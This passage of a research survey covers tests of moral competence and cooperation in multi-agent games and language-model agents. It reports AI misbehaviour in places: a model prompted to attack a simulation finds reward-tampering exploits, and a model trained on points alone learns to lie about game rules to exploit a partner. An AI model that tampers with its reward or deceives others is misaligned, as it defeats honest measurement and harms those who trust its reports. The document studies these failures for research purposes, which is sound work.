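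The size of the sacrifice is also uncertain. If a fruit is worth 1, eating it adds 40 to the sum of the tall agent's smoothed rewards over time. For a tall agent that stays ahead of its partner, the extra guilt comes to 30, 20 or 10 points for A, B and C before discounting. Eating less fruit can therefore increase the tall agent's own total reward. The tall agent might also settle beside the yellow fruit, which it can digest as well as the red, and then help without crossing the desert each time. A researcher repeating the experiment should record where the tall agent spends its time and how much total reward it loses on each trip.

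### Commitment or habit?

The paper illustrates the test with a charity volunteer who may only want to impress a date. If the date leaves and the volunteer goes home, impressing the date was probably the reason for volunteering. Concern for the charity is a better explanation if the volunteer stays and keeps coming as the shifts get longer. Everyone has a limit, so the test is how much hardship a person or agent will accept before stopping.

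Animal researchers measure this limit directly. In one method, an animal has to respond 2 times for a reward, then 4, 8, 16 and so on, until it gives up. Its break point is the largest number of responses it completed for a single reward.

For a helpful agent, a simple model of the break point is

c* = b + w × v

where b is what the agent gets in return for helping, v is the benefit to the other agent, and w is how much the helper values that benefit. Suppose helping gives the other agent 6 points. A helper that expects nothing back but values the other's points half as much as its own will pay up to 3. A purely selfish helper that expects 3 points in return will also pay up to 3. Raising the cost therefore measures concern for others only if the researcher has removed or measured the return.

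The model also assumes that the agent responds to hardship. An agent that has learned a fixed routine may carry fruit across a desert of any width, and its persistence would look like extreme devotion. In animal experiments, continuing to act after the reward has lost its value is a standard sign of habit, because an animal acting for the reward would stop.

For this reason, the paper sets two conditions for saying that one agent acts more morally than another. Its morally relevant behavior must be less sensitive to cost, and its morally neutral behavior must still adapt to cost. The experiment tested only the first, so the researchers drew no conclusion about the agents' moral cognition. They also thought their agents would probably act the same if the short agent were absent, which would make the helping look much more like a routine.

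A neutral control could use the same desert, with the tall agent carrying a fruit across it to a machine that gives a fixed number of points and benefits nobody else. If the agent gives up this errand when the trip becomes too long but still makes equally long trips to help the short agent, general inflexibility no longer explains its helping well. The agent should have as much practice at the errand as at helping, because otherwise it might abandon the errand from lack of practice.

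### Performance and competence

In February 2026, Haas and colleagues published a paper in *Nature* on how to test the moral abilities of language models. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, describes it with help from co-author Joshua May. The paper distinguishes moral performance, which is producing appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them for the reasons that make them appropriate.

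*Discerning What Matters* (2025) uses arithmetic to explain the difference between performance and competence. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to math problems would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that multiplication always makes numbers larger. It would perform like a person without being competent at mathematics. The Moral Turing Test, named in the title of Haas's earlier abstract, has the same limitation, because a machine passes if people cannot distinguish its moral responses from a human's.

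According to UAB Reporter, the *Nature* paper describes several difficulties in testing for competence. A sandbox can help with most of them.

Language models have read the standard moral test questions and the commentary on them, so the paper calls for new questions designed so that guessing won't work. In a sandbox, a researcher could alter the game Cleanup so that waste cleared from one river flows into another group's orchard. Once agents have had a chance to discover where the waste goes, an agent that only recognizes the game will keep cleaning, while one that responds to the effects of cleaning has a reason to stop.

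Language models sometimes reverse a moral judgment when only the format of the question changes. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" affected answers. The equivalent in a gridworld is to rotate the map, recolor the fruit or reorder the list of actions.

The paper proposes varying both morally relevant and irrelevant details. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. A sandbox suits this method particularly well because the researcher can change one fact at a time while keeping the rest of the world the same. In the fruit world, the short agent's hunger should affect how much help it gets, but the color of the ground should not.

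Norms vary between cultures, and no test can settle which ones an agent should follow. In the trolley example above, pushing the bystander scores 0.004 or 0.796 depending on which norm comes first. A sandbox can show which norm an agent follows and how consistently, but people still have to decide whether that norm is right.

Sandboxes have another advantage over written dilemmas, which often point out what matters. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that the vast majority used scenarios in which the morally relevant features were already highlighted. This can change the result. In two 2025 experiments described in MINT's *Language Model Moral Competence*, language models generally did better than non-experts on standard written cases, but several did significantly worse than people when irrelevant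 details surrounded the important ones. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current models, but the written cases still have this weakness.

In Cleanup, an agent has to notice for itself that the river is getting dirtier and that the same neighbor always cleans it, because nothing on the map marks the river as a responsibility. If a researcher writes "you are free riding on your neighbor" into the agent's observations, the test no longer measures whether the agent can recognize this on its own.

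### Looking inside a policy

Behavioral tests treat the agent as a closed box. With a policy trained from scratch, researchers can also design the network so that they can see which facts it uses. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, did this with concept bottleneck policies. The network first estimates a set of facts that people can understand, such as where another agent is, which way it faces and where the nearest pollution is. It then chooses an action from those estimates alone. Training rewards good play and penalizes wrong estimates:

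total loss = reinforcement learning loss + λ × concept loss

where λ sets the importance of accurate estimates. The researcher can overwrite one estimate while the agent plays and observe what changes.

In a cooking game, Grupen overwrote all of the agents' estimates about their teammates. One pair's reward collapsed, which showed that its members relied on each other. Another pair, whose members worked on separate sides of the kitchen, was unaffected. Grupen also identified agents that contributed nothing by overwriting an agent's estimates about itself. The team's reward fell sharply if that agent had been working and stayed the same if it had been standing still.

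Grupen's Clean Up experiment is closer to a moral question. Overwriting the agents' estimates reduced the rewards of agents 1 and 2 together, which at first suggested that they were coordinating. A statistical comparison of each change's effects showed no direct link between the two agents, but it did link agent 1's estimate of the nearest pollution to its estimate of which way agent 4 was facing. When agent 4 left the orchard to clean the river, apples appeared in the area it had left, and agent 1 used both estimates to decide when to go and eat them. When either estimate was wrong, agent 1 strayed and collided with agent 2.

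This is stronger evidence of free riding than a low cleaning count, because it shows that agent 1's success depended on following the cleaner's movements. It still does not reveal a motive, because an agent waiting for its turn to clean would also need to watch the cleaner. The researcher therefore has to look at what the agent does with the information. The method can also miss facts that the designer did not include among the concepts. Overwriting an estimate may disrupt a network's behavior only because the new value never appeared in training, although Grupen found similar results with familiar and unfamiliar values in the cooking game.

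This kind of test is easier with the tall agent because it already observes a running record of both agents' rewards. A researcher could leave the world unchanged but alter the record to show, falsely, that the short agent has eaten well. If the tall agent then stops helping, it was relying on the record of its partner's reward. If it keeps helping, it may be responding to the short agent's failed attempts to pick fruit, or following a routine.

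### When to use moral words

Researchers disagree about how much evidence they need before calling an agent "moral". *Black Box Deployed* (Brophy, 2025) argues that language models' internal workings are too opaque for older criteria, which relied on people being able to inspect an agent's reasoning. Brophy proposes ten functional criteria instead, including sensitivity to context. The opposing view, described in the opening section, is that a policy that depends only on reward reflects no moral considerations, however well the agent behaves.

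The functional view lets researchers apply the same behavioral test to people and machines. But good behavior in one situation is not enough for the functional view, because people also care about reasons. According to *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, they tend to judge volunteering for selfish reasons as morally worse than not volunteering at all. A functional account of morality therefore needs evidence of what the agent's conduct responds to, which the tests in this section can provide.

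Until such evidence exists, it is better to describe the conduct. "The agent helped until the desert was ten squares wide" is a description of what happened, while calling the agent altruistic also predicts what it will do in untested situations. Words for selfish motives need the same care. Rosen and colleagues say that agents trained on the task reward had a strong tendency toward self-preservation, but the reward itself subtracted 100 points whenever the agent came to harm.

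### A short procedure

The following tests suit any world in which one agent can help another at some loss to itself. The agents need training in varied conditions, for example with and without a partner, so that they can learn to respond to the differences. The test should use values or combinations of these conditions that the agents did not meet in training. Learning should be switched off during the test, and each test condition should include several independently trained agents.

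1. **Vary the cost.** Make helping gradually more expensive, and do the same for a neutral errand with a fixed payoff. If the agent gives up the errand but continues to help at the same price, helping has some additional value to it. If it never gives up either, it is probably inflexible. If it stops helping as soon as the cost exceeds what it gets back, the help was probably instrumental.
2. **Remove the beneficiary.** Take away the other agent, or leave it in place but make it unable to use the help. If the agent carries on, it is following a habit or gaining from the act in some other way. If it stops, its conduct depends on the recipient, but perhaps only because recipients usually return the favor. To check, bring the recipient back without any means of repaying or punishing the helper.
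3. **Change irrelevant features.** Recolor the map, rotate it or move the starting positions. If helping falls although the agent can still find its way and pick fruit, the conduct was tied to appearances. If helping continues, make a relevant change too, such as giving the short agent plenty of fruit within reach. Help should then decline, and an agent that helps just as much is not responding to need.
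4. **Change who is watching.** Hide the agent's contributions from the others, or move possible punishers out of sight. If it helps less, reputation or fear of sanctions was part of the reason. If it helps as much as before, it may not need an audience, or it may never have learned that an audience matters. Training should therefore include observers that sometimes reward helpers or fine free riders, and the agent must be able to tell when they are present.

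## Placing language models in these worlds

Every agent described so far learned to play inside its world. A language model can play without training there, but it needs a harness. Whoever writes the harness decides how much the model knows about the dilemma and what it remembers, and these choices can make the same model look generous or greedy.

### What the model reads

In OpenSocialJax, Guo and colleagues query the model separately for each agent at every step. A fixed prompt explains the rules. A second message, which the harness rewrites each time, describes what the agent can see, what each available action would do, and what it has learned so far. The model replies with an action, a short reason, its current goal and at most one change to its notes. The five agents cannot talk to each other or see each other's scores. A trial of 400 steps takes up to 2,000 queries and an episode of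 five trials takes up to 10,000, which is probably one reason the researchers sampled only three configurations of each world.

How a harness presents the map can determine whether an agent is able to behave well. In *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024) adapted Melting Pot's Commons Harvest for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and first showed the models a grid of symbols. The models had trouble working out where things were, so the researchers switched to sentences that gave each object's coordinates. An agent can choose to spare the last apple on a tree only if it can tell which apple that is. The OpenSocialJax harness provides both a labeled map and coordinates.

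Badly formatted replies can also distort the results. In OpenSocialJax, an agent that gives an invalid reply stays where it is for that step. Depending on the world, this can look like restraint or free riding, so researchers should report how often replies are invalid.

The OpenSocialJax prompts describe most of the dilemma to the agents. In the Cleanup version, agents read that "Cleaning the river helps everyone; apples go to whoever gets there first." In the Harvest version, they read that a patch eaten bare produces nothing more for the rest of the trial. Ignorance of this rule therefore can't explain why an agent strips a patch, but an agent that spares one may only be responding to the prompt. The prompts also make the agent's own score its objective, so an agent that free rides is partly following instructions. The sample replies could also influence behavior, since both samples in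 the Harvest prompt show an agent heading for an apple and neither shows an agent waiting for one to regrow.

Mosquera and colleagues let their models choose high-level actions, such as exploring or going to a position, and left the individual steps to software. This prevents many navigation errors, but an action's name can affect how a model interprets it. One action, "immobilize player", fires a beam that takes a rival out of the game for five steps. Agents told to be cooperative rarely used it, and they earned less reward than agents told to be selfish. Agents with no assigned personality earned the most. Mosquera and colleagues conclude that the models equated cooperation with not attacking, even when an attack might be the only way to stop an overharvester. All the groups moved toward a tree's last apple about equally often, so the instruction to cooperate reduced attacks but did not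 make agents harvest more carefully.

A language model retains nothing from one query to the next unless the harness includes it in the prompt. In OpenSocialJax, the harness records what happened when the agent used a tool or ate an apple, and the agent writes its own notes on how to play. After each trial, the model condenses its notes into a short list. This list carries over with the harness's record and a summary of the agent's own apples and cleaning and what it saw others do. The summary omits the team's total. Guo and colleagues suggest that agents may attribute a good score to their own harvesting and overlook the cleaning that made it possible. The same model might free-ride less if the harness also reported how the cleaning affected the harvest.

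### Hidden rules

OpenSocialJax adds rules that agents have to discover for themselves, which makes it harder for a model to rely on a strategy it has read about. In the Cleanup version, an agent makes a cleaning tool by picking up two base tools in the right order. Seven of the 16 possible ordered pairs produce a working tool, and each tool does a different job. Dark waste needs lightening twice before an agent can clear it. In the Harvest version, apples come in five colors and three stages of ripeness, which determine how many points an apple is worth and how quickly a new one replaces it. Each world has more than 50 million possible sets of rules, and the set stays the same throughout an episode.

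In the first trial of the Cleanup version, most teams spent a quarter to a third of their steps testing tools. They kept what they had learned, and almost every model scored higher in the second trial. Several models' scores then fell as their agents cleaned less.

The records of one GPT-6-Sol agent show how a team can start free riding. In the first two trials, the agent cleared no waste and ate 10 and then 15 apples. It concluded that its teammates should clean while it harvested. By step 116 of the third trial, it could see no apples, and all four teammates were in the orchard with it. It did not set off to check the river until then.

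In the Harvest version, every team eventually exhausted the orchard, but teams of Claude Opus 5.5 kept it productive for much longer because their agents waited for apples to regrow. The other seven models stripped it early every time and did not improve with experience. After the first trial, one of Claude's agents wrote, "Never take the last 3 of a patch." But from the third trial on, almost all of Claude's agents concluded that holding back did not help because the other agents stripped the patches anyway. Those other agents were copies of the same model, but the prompt did not mention this.

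### One cooperator among four others

Guo and colleagues also ran mixed teams in which Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Sol, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash each controlled one agent. In the Cleanup version, Claude's share of the cleaning grew over the trials, while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped cleaning. Claude's agent noted that one teammate never cleaned, but it kept cleaning anyway. The mixed team collected more apples than any team made up of copies of one model, except the all-Claude team. But Claude earned far less than it had among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained the most.

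In the Harvest version, Claude's agents stopped holding back. They wrote that "Apples held back mostly go to others" and began eating quickly, though they still picked apples at their most valuable stage. One agent tried to stop the worst offender by zapping it, which sends the target back to a starting point and freezes it for 12 steps, but this did not work. The mixed team exhausted the orchard as fast as the other models' own teams had, and Claude's score fell to the level of the rest.

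Guo and colleagues describe Claude's agent as a cooperator, but self-interest could explain much of the difference between the two games. In the Cleanup version, a lone cleaner gets more reward than it would if nobody cleaned, so an agent whose teammates have stopped may do best to continue. In the Harvest version, defecting brings more reward however many others cooperate, so an agent gains nothing by sparing apples for rivals. These payoffs come from runs with GPT-6-Luna and may differ somewhat for Claude. A better test of generosity would be to put Claude's agent among teammates that already clean enough for apples to grow and see whether it still does some of the cleaning.

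### What the notes can show

The notes give researchers an explanation in the agent's own words, which a policy trained from scratch does not provide. One GPT-6-Sol agent recorded that it had cleared no waste despite eight shots, and decided, "Let them handle most cleaning while I harvest." Judged only by a count of cleaned cells, the agent would look like a free rider, but the note suggests that it first tried to clean and failed.

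However, the explanation may be incomplete or wrong. Agents are prompted to write lessons on how to play, so they will tend to write about what raises their score, even if other things influence them. They also don't always follow their plans. For example, after the second trial, a GLM-5.3-Flash agent planned to clear part of the river and then move to the orchard, but it cleared nothing in the third trial. The published notes are also a small selection from thousands of steps. A researcher can test whether a note matters by replaying the same moment with that note deleted or reversed. If the agent makes the same move, the note was probably not the reason for it.

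### Unwilling or unable?

An agent may fail to clean because it would rather eat or because it can't make the right tool. The table shows some measurements that help separate these explanations, all from teams of copies. The Cleanup figures cover the second to fifth trials.

| Model | Cleanup: steps spent making tools per cell treated | Cleanup: step of the team's first apple | Harvest: apples eaten at their most valuable stage | Harvest: points per apple | Harvest: return per agent |
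|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.58 | 47 | 72% | 0.84 | 13.5 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 1.36 | 74 | 52% | 0.73 | 10.2 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 2.09 | 94 | 42% | 0.66 | 8.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.71 | 75 | 35% | 0.61 | 8.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 2.00 | 153 | 37% | 0.63 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.08 | 179 | 46% | 0.69 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.35 | 188 | 37% | 0.62 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 10.15 | 257 | 37% | 0.61 | 8.4 |

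Qwen3.5-4B spent about ten steps making tools for every cell it cleared or lightened, often because it lost a working tool by picking up another. Its poor results in Cleanup mostly reflect a lack of skill. GPT-6-Sol was the most efficient toolmaker, but its teams cleaned less in later trials, so a lack of skill probably does not explain their decline.

In Harvest, agents had learned between 63% and 78% of the payoffs by the end, but they differed in how well they used what they had learned. Dividing each return by the points per apple suggests that Claude's agents ate about 16 apples each and the others about 14. Claude's lead therefore came at least as much from picking apples at the right stage as from having more apples to pick, so its score overstates the effect of restraint. The models' settings also differed; DeepSeek, for example, played without a separate reasoning stage because that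 stage had often made it reason for too long.

### Taking away the map

Using a world without a map also rules out poor navigation. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) does this with GovSim, a set of three commons dilemmas played entirely in text. In one, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then see everyone's catch and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to that limit, but the lake collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons.

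The group can take 50 tons a month, or 10 tons per agent, from a full lake indefinitely. Taking slightly more can ruin the fishery within three months. If each agent takes 12 tons, the lake starts the second month with 80 tons and the third with 40, which is less than the 60 they want.

GPT-4o did best of the 15 models tested. It sustained the resource for a full year in 53% of runs, while most of the others never did. These models are now old, but researchers still use GovSim, for example in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026).

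Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to poor forecasting. In support of this, the models did better in the fishing version than in those about grazing sheep or polluting a river, although all three use the same mathematics. Agents also kept the resource alive longer when the researchers added a prompt based on universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) gives the wording of this prompt, which warns that the resource will shrink if everyone takes more than a stated amount. The prompt therefore combined a moral consideration with the answer to the forecasting problem. Giving agents the amount without mentioning what happens if everyone exceeds it would help show which part made the difference.

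An agent that misjudges the resource can also do harm by taking too little. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues built a fishery in which agents must learn from experience how their effort affects their catch. Each agent consumes a fixed amount every round and starves if its savings run out. When the fish multiplied quickly, some groups of smaller models that started with altruistic beliefs caught too little and starved, while groups of the same models that started with selfish beliefs often lasted longer.

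One-shot matrix games remove the long-term planning as well. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four such games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, with instructions to maximize their own points. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games, but the others nearly always defected. The instruction could explain this defection, though poor navigation or forecasting can't. As with OpenSocialJax, the results show how models behave when told to look after their own score, not what they would do without that instruction.

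### Agreements, votes and strangers

Even models with selfish instructions cooperated more when Tewolde and colleagues changed the rules. One change let players agree on a contract before the game. Suppose a contract for the Prisoner's Dilemma in the first section requires anyone who defects to pay the other player 2. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector yields 2 instead of 0, which is more than the 1 from mutual defection. A selfish player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other player does.

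Another change let players delegate their choice to a mediator with a published plan, such as cooperating only if both players delegate. The table shows average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

| Rule added to the game | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Play repeatedly with the same partner | 0.59 |
| Change partners and see each one's recent record | 0.32 |
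| Also see the records of the partner's past partners | 0.23 |
| Mediator | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.80 |

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which people switch to whichever models earn the most. With repeated play, mediators or contracts, the average payoff rose to almost 1. The models' most common reasons for their choices were their own payoffs and the strategic logic of the game, which suggests that the rules made cooperation profitable without making the models less selfish. Reputation worked less well, perhaps because the models had trouble interpreting long histories. They even cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record.

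Communication and shared norms can help too. In GovSim, letting agents talk reduced overuse by 21%, and most of what they said was negotiation. Gupta and colleagues let agents vote on a norm for the whole group and learn from how well others were doing. Groups that could do neither lasted about 16 rounds on average, while groups that started with selfish beliefs and could vote but not learn from others lasted about 38. Agents in OpenSocialJax can't negotiate or vote, so their failures may not carry over to settings where agents can.

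Agreements are still vulnerable to newcomers. Piatti and colleagues added a greedy agent to a GovSim community of four GPT-4o agents after three months. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53% to 33%, and the harvest was divided much less equally. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch at first, then took less after talking with the others.

The 2024 Concordia contest tested language-model agents among strangers more broadly. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes its five text-based settings, which include haggling over fruit, organizing a strike and negotiating an alliance between villages. Agents took resident and visitor tests like those in Melting Pot. Every team had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, and could write only the code around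 it, so differences between entries came from that code.

The average score was 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents clearly outperformed a standard baseline. Agents did worse in scenarios that called for persuasion or for discouraging antisocial behavior. Smith and colleagues caution that the model sometimes produced meaningless output and that many entries scored much better on the practice scenarios than in the final. The low average is therefore weak evidence about how willing language models are to cooperate, especially now that far more capable ones are available.

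### One program for every agent

A language model can also write a program that plays the game, instead of choosing every move itself. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write Python programs for Gathering and for a version of Cleanup in which an agent loses 1 point for each cleaning shot. All ten agents run the same program, which can read the entire state of the world. After each test, the model receives the results and revises the program, three times in all.

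This arrangement largely removes the dilemma. In the earlier five-player example, a player that decides only for itself gains 5 points by defecting. When one program decides for all five players, each defection lowers their total by 35 points, so allowing free-riding doesn't help if the aim is a high average. The Claude agents in OpenSocialJax stopped sparing apples because they could not count on the others to do the same. A shared program doesn't have this problem, although it still has to decide who cleans and when.

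Gallego compared two kinds of feedback. Some models received only the average reward per agent, while others also received measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, which Perolat and colleagues introduced. All were instructed to maximize the average reward. In Cleanup, the extra measures raised the group's reward per step from 1.79 to 2.75 with Gemini and from 1.14 to 1.37 with Claude. Equality also improved. Each condition had only three runs, and the ranges overlapped, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

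Gallego's explanation is that a low average reward is ambiguous. Apples don't grow if too few agents clean, but if too many do, they lose more points to cleaning than the extra apples are worth. Both mistakes can produce the same average, but they call for opposite corrections. Low sustainability points to too little cleaning, and low equality to too much, because the cleaners lose points while others eat. The programs fit this account. Models given the extra measures wrote code that adjusted the number of cleaners to the pollution, while models without them assigned fixed roles. In Gathering, which has no such ambiguity, the extra measures made almost no difference to the total reward.

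In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) added a second AI agent, which rewrote the prompts, feedback and tools of the model that wrote the programs. The second agent's goal was a high total reward in some runs and a high return for the worst-off agent in others. With Gemini writing the Cleanup programs, the first goal produced an average return of about 320 per agent, but the worst-off agent finished at −211 because the programs gave some agents the permanent job of cleaning. With the second goal, the average was about 316 and the worst-off agent received 290. Switching to the second goal therefore barely reduced the group's total with Gemini, but reduced it by almost a fifth with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

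All four runs with the second goal produced an explicit way of sharing the work fairly, usually by rotating the cleaning duty, while none of the runs with the first goal did. The second AI agent devised these arrangements itself, but only when Gallego had chosen a goal that required them. Gallego therefore treats the cooperation as a solution to a joint scheduling problem, not as something self-interested agents settled on.

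Programs with full access to the world can also cheat. In a separate test for the first paper, Gallego prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to attack the simulation, and it found five attacks. Some multiplied the reward by as much as 59 and also improved the social measures. Anyone who runs programs written by a model therefore needs to check that the programs have not tampered with the world before interpreting high equality as fairness.

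## Training language models in dilemmas

A language model that plays through a harness keeps the same weights however the game goes. Researchers can also train the model on the points it earns in a dilemma, which changes its weights. Small networks trained this way usually learn to defect, but they start from scratch. A language model already has habits from human writing and its developer's training, often including cooperation, so it might be harder to train to defect.

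### Three games and a selfish reward

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested this with open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They used three games, each with two players and ten rounds.

The first was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The prompt called the moves A and B and never named the game, which made it harder for a model to rely on descriptions of the game in its training data.

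In the second game, Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls. An item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both can see all the values. Each player submits a claim, and a fixed rule divides the items based on the two claims.

Trust and Split adds conversation. Two players divide ten coins, and each holds a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. Each player sends one message, then both submit their claims, and the game reveals the hands and claims before the next round. The pair does best if both are honest and the player who values the coins more takes them all.

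The temptation to cheat in Trust and Split is small. Suppose equal claims split the coins equally and each player has the winning hand half the time. Two cooperators then average 50 points each per round, while two greedy players, who always claim everything, average 27.5 each. When a greedy player faces a cooperator, the greedy player averages 52.5 and the cooperator averages 25. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player gains 2.5 points by being greedy against a cooperator, but each player loses 22.5 points relative to mutual cooperation if both are greedy.

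To train a model, Piche and colleagues added a small adapter, a set of extra weights about 0.1% of the model's size, and left the rest alone. The same model played both sides. In half the games its partner was the current version, and in the other half usually an earlier one. The algorithm ran games in groups with the same random events and scored each move by comparison:

advantage = return that followed the move − average return in the group's other games

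Training makes moves with a positive advantage more likely. Each player's return counted only its own points.

Every model ended up greedy in every game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all of them began with scores above the payoff for mutual defection and gradually fell to it. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly scored better than greedy play before falling back to it, while the Llama and Gemma models scored poorly at first and then became greedy without first doing better. The loss of an existing cooperative habit is therefore clearest in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The trained agents in Split No-Comm claimed the maximum of every item, including those they valued less. In Trust and Split, they told each other the truth about their hands and then both claimed all the coins.

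### How the cooperation disappears

The Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs show how a selfish reward can produce this result even though both players lose by it.

1. At first the model sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects, so each group of games contains examples of both.
2. Suppose its partner cooperates 80% of the time, whatever happened before. Cooperating earns 2.4 points per round on average and defecting earns 4.2, so training makes defection more common.
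3. The partner runs on the same weights, or on a recent copy of them, so it soon defects more too. The algorithm does not anticipate this.
4. Once the partner cooperates only 20% of the time, cooperating earns 0.6 and defecting 1.8. Training keeps pushing in the same direction, although the average payoff has fallen from about 2.8 to 1.6.
5. When both players always defect, each gets 1. A player that experiments with cooperation gets 0, so chance experiments do not lead back.

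Retaliation could interrupt this sequence. Against a partner that copies the player's last move, a strategy called tit-for-tat, cooperating for ten rounds is worth 19.5 points and defecting throughout is worth 10.5, at the researchers' discount factor of 0.9. If the untrained models had retaliated reliably, selfish training would have rewarded continued cooperation, but presumably they did not retaliate often enough.

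Piche and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against GPT-5 nano, whose weights stayed fixed. After about 150 training steps, the Qwen agent began to pull ahead in Trust and Split, and the gap kept widening. It sometimes lied about the rules, for instance by stating that scissors beat rock, and GPT-5 nano accepted the resulting unfair split.

This is good evidence that training on points alone can teach a model to deceive. It is weaker evidence that advanced models are easy to exploit, because GPT-5 nano was a small model running at low reasoning effort. Its losses in Trust and Split probably came from credulity rather than generosity, since *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) found that it cooperated only 1.5% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

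### Training that takes account of the partner's learning

Piche and colleagues' remedy, Advantage Alignment, changes how strongly training reinforces each move. If A is the agent's own advantage and B is its partner's, the weight on a move at step t is

A_t + βγ × B_t × (discounted sum of the agent's own earlier advantages)

Here γ is a discount factor and β sets the strength of the new term. The partner is also learning, so if its good treatment of the agent tends to be followed by good results for itself, it will learn to treat the agent well more often.

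In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the researchers set β at 0.5 and γ at 0.9. Suppose defecting has an advantage of 1 for the agent and −2 for its partner. If earlier rounds went well for the agent, with a sum of 3, the weight is 1 − 2.7 = −1.7, and training discourages the defection. If they went badly, with a sum of −3, the weight is 1 + 2.7 = 3.7, and training encourages it. The agent learns to reciprocate because earlier rounds determine whether training encourages or discourages the same move.

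Across eight training runs, the agents learned tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They cooperated with copies of themselves and with unconditional cooperators, and they lost only the first round against agents that always defected. In Split No-Comm, they received about 86% of the payoff from full cooperation, and a single defection could set off lasting retaliation.

In Trust and Split, the researchers compared Advantage Alignment agents with agents trained on the sum of both players' points. The shared-reward agents got the maximum possible score with each other, but greedy agents easily exploited them. The Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with cooperators and almost always defected against greedy partners. When the researchers froze an Advantage Alignment agent and trained a selfish opponent against it, the opponent learned to cooperate because no other strategy scored higher.

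These agents get no reward for fairness or for anyone else's points, so their cooperation is a form of self-interest. However, the algorithm requires the partner's score during training, and it reinforces reciprocity by design. Piche and colleagues tested the agents with new partners but only in games they had trained on, so the results don't show whether an agent that learned tit-for-tat over moves A and B would also reciprocate when dividing coins.

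### Varied partners and shared rewards

Changing the training partners may make a special algorithm for cooperation unnecessary. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, selfish agents learned to cooperate because their training partners included agents with random fixed strategies. This worked only when the selfish agents had to infer which partner they faced from its behavior. When the researchers told them at the start of each game, they learned to defect.

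Piche and colleagues also varied the partners by saving earlier versions of the model, yet their selfish agents still became greedy. Old copies of one model drifting toward defection are probably much more alike than random strategies are. The comparison is loose because the cooperative agents were small networks trained only on this game. Language models already adapt to what they read in a prompt, so a natural next step would be to repeat that experiment with a language model.

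Language models first have to learn to play gridworlds. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) put models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters into Cleanup and Commons Harvest in teams of seven. Before training, one model chose the cleaning beam in 95.8% of its decisions in Cleanup but never turned to face the waste. Training it on single moves merely raised the figure to 98.4%. The researchers then gave the models a menu of feasible actions, such as "clean dirt" at a given position, and had software handle the movement. They also gave each agent its own adapter.

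With these changes, that model's teams went from collecting no apples in Cleanup to collecting about 93 per episode. In one trained team, three agents ate, three cleaned and one hardly moved, though nobody had assigned roles. When all seven agents shared one adapter, the team collected almost nothing, apparently because a single policy could not fill both roles.

The Harvest result is closer to restraint. Untrained models with the menu stripped all six patches by about step 200, while trained ones kept an average of 2.5 patches alive to step 400. The harvest rose only from about 77 apples to 98, so the reward alone would not have shown most of the change. But every agent's reward was the whole team's harvest. Mao and Perrault show that small language models can learn to divide work and spare apples when they have a common goal. They did not test whether models trained on individual rewards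 would behave the same way.

### Moral rewards

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, building moral motives into the reward. They used utilitarian and norm-based rewards like those they had given small agents the year before. The models learned the behavior these rewards encouraged, and moral training could also undo a selfish strategy that a model had learned first.

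The researchers then tested the trained models in four other matrix games, and some of the moral behavior carried over. But the utilitarian model cooperated in every game, even where joint defection would give the pair a higher joint payoff, so it had probably learned to cooperate rather than to raise the joint payoff. Swapping the labels of the two actions also changed the models' behavior, which suggests that part of what they had learned was tied to the labels themselves.

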